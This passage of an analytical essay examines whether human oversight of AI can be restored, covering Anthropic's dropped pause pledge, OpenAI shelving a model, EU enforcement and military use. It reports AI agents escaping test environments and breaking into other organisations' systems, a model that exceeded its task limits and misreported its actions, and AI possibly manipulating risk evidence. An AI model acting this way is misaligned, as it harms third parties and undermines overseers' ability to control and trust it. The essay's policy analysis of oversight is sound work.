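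It is not known whether the laboratories could go back to relying on people. They still employ many capable researchers, but people also have to be able to judge whether the AI's work is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that once AI research is this automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's AI, mostly to analyse data.

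### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A laboratory's most important human check is the power to stop the training or use of its models. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached specified capability levels. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The levels had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge while slower studies remained inconclusive. Politicians had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful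 developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Here Anthropic makes the displacement argument itself, but as a forecast, and it concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". A company that wants to continue anyway also has a motive to blame its competitors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI.

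The change may have removed less than it seemed to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and think it better to admit this than to retain a promise nobody would follow. They also note that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold. But they argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which a published risk report isn't, and that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, may now weaken theirs.

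When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, its policy called for better security, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review, but not for a pause. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

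Conditional promises like these could in principle get several firms to keep a check that none would keep alone. But suppose three laboratories adopt the same policy and none can verify the others' safeguards. Each is willing to delay if the other two have strong safeguards, but none has evidence that they do, so nobody delays. An inspector with access to all three could break the deadlock by providing that evidence. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Brinsa reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

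A company can also easily change a promise in its own policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were minor, and some strengthened outside review, but the company needed only its board's approval, after consulting a trust that oversees its mission. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, would need a new law to stop its manual fraud reviews.

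### OpenAI shelves a model

Competitive pressure doesn't always lead a company to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within the limits of its task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

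OpenAI gave up a model that observers expected to be a major improvement, at a time when it was releasing new models every few weeks. No authority had ordered this, so it was restraint rather than a reversal. It is still evidence against the strongest version of the displacement argument, that a firm in a race can't hold anything back.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited sacrifice, however, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The faults also mattered to customers, since a business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did, just as Klarna's customers didn't want poor service. A harder test would be a model that serves its buyers well but endangers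 other people. A company that cancels a public release could also still use the model in its own research.

### The European Commission's powers

Unlike METR, the European Commission can enforce rules for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office has had this power under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

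The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the requests in October and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

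These incidents had identifiable victims, unlike most risks from AI research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the law covers them. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks that arise from development, so the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do that. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach real systems, though the Act's definition seems meant for planned trials rather than accidents. It may also matter whether a company was already selling the model it was testing.

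If the exemption applies, the Commission could keep a finished model away from European customers but would have little power over how a laboratory uses AI in its own research, where METR measured the acceleration. If it doesn't apply, the Commission still can't physically shut down computers in California. Its leverage is access to the European market, much as California's leverage over Waymo is access to its roads. A fine alone might not deter a laboratory. The maximum would be €1.2 billion for a hypothetical laboratory with yearly sales of €40 billion, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

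Foreign competition also matters more here than in most of the earlier cases, because a country that slows research on the most capable models might lose its lead. Such competition has already helped to delay some of Europe's rules.

### Military and intelligence use

Within its own country, a defence ministry resembles the benefits office because it has no competitor and a minister can change its rules with one decision. The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Internationally, though, every state has rivals, and no regulator can bind them all.

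Victims of an attack are often easy to identify, but they rarely learn whether software helped choose the target. Courts usually decline to review such attacks. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case brought on behalf of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike, because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges shouldn't review. Nobody in that case alleged that a machine had chosen the target, but the same doctrine would be an obstacle to a case alleging that one had.

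The time available for a human check varies. A drone that has lost its radio link can't wait for an operator, while officers drawing up a list of targets have hours or days. But having time doesn't guarantee a real check. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a suspected militant, although they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people were killed after only a nominal human check.

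A dispute in February 2026 showed how competition among AI suppliers can weaken the limits they set on military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so the human check on weapons may have survived. Anthropic challenged the penalty in court, but lifting it would not require human control of weapons.

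Fallback capacity is also unknown, because armed forces don't publish how many analysts could do the work without software. They have a reason to keep some of these analysts, since an enemy may jam or hack the machines.

### Two forecasts

Kulveit and colleagues, who made the displacement argument, expect competition and dependence to make lost control hard to regain. If they are right, reversals would become rarer and slower as AI improves. Those that did happen would restore something easy to provide, such as a stop button or an automatic limit, rather than a person who decides each case. Rules would weaken wherever a rival escapes them, and some orders to bring people back would fail because nobody is left who can do the work.

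The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and because errors are dangerous in areas such as medicine. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which gives institutions time to respond. They also argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially worthwhile, and that regulation should strengthen firms' incentive to control it.

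If they are right, we should expect reversals to continue, mostly one industry at a time and under laws much like existing ones. We should also expect firms to undo many mistakes before anyone orders them to, and authorities to act, usually, while most organisations still know how to work without the system.

Much of the evidence from ordinary firms fits this second forecast. Klarna brought people back, California restricted Waymo within days, and Uber now provides human reviews. OpenAI's decision also fits, because the model's faults made it a worse product. The evidence from the laboratories fits the first forecast better. Anthropic gave up a unilateral promise because of its rivals, and the speed of its research may have doubled before any regulator had opened a formal investigation. The studies of lost skills also favour the first forecast, but only weakly, because they are small or their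 results have other explanations. Australia's aged care assessments fit neither forecast well, because the government has refused to restore an override even though it has trained assessors and no competitor.

METR's findings don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because faster research belongs to the first of their three steps, and their argument depends mainly on the third. Their essay doesn't settle the military case either, because they explicitly leave it out. Their evidence on adoption is also getting old, since it predates the agents firms have today. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

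The two sides disagree above all about whether adoption takes longer than a reversal. If adoption grows steadily, the share of organisations that already depend on a system when the reversal comes is roughly:

D = T ÷ A

Here T is the time to reversal and A is the years until every organisation has adopted the system. D can't exceed 100%. Suppose a reversal takes three years, a little less than Robodebt's took. If adoption takes 20 years, only 15% of organisations depend on the system by then, and the rest still have people doing the work, like the Indiana counties that the new welfare system never reached. If adoption takes five years, 60% depend on it. If adoption takes two years, every organisation depends on it, and the regulator has to rebuild the skill from nothing.

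A could shrink if agents can do the slow work of adoption, such as connecting a firm's old databases and rewriting its procedures. It is already close to zero inside the laboratories, because the people who build a model can use it before anyone else has heard of it.
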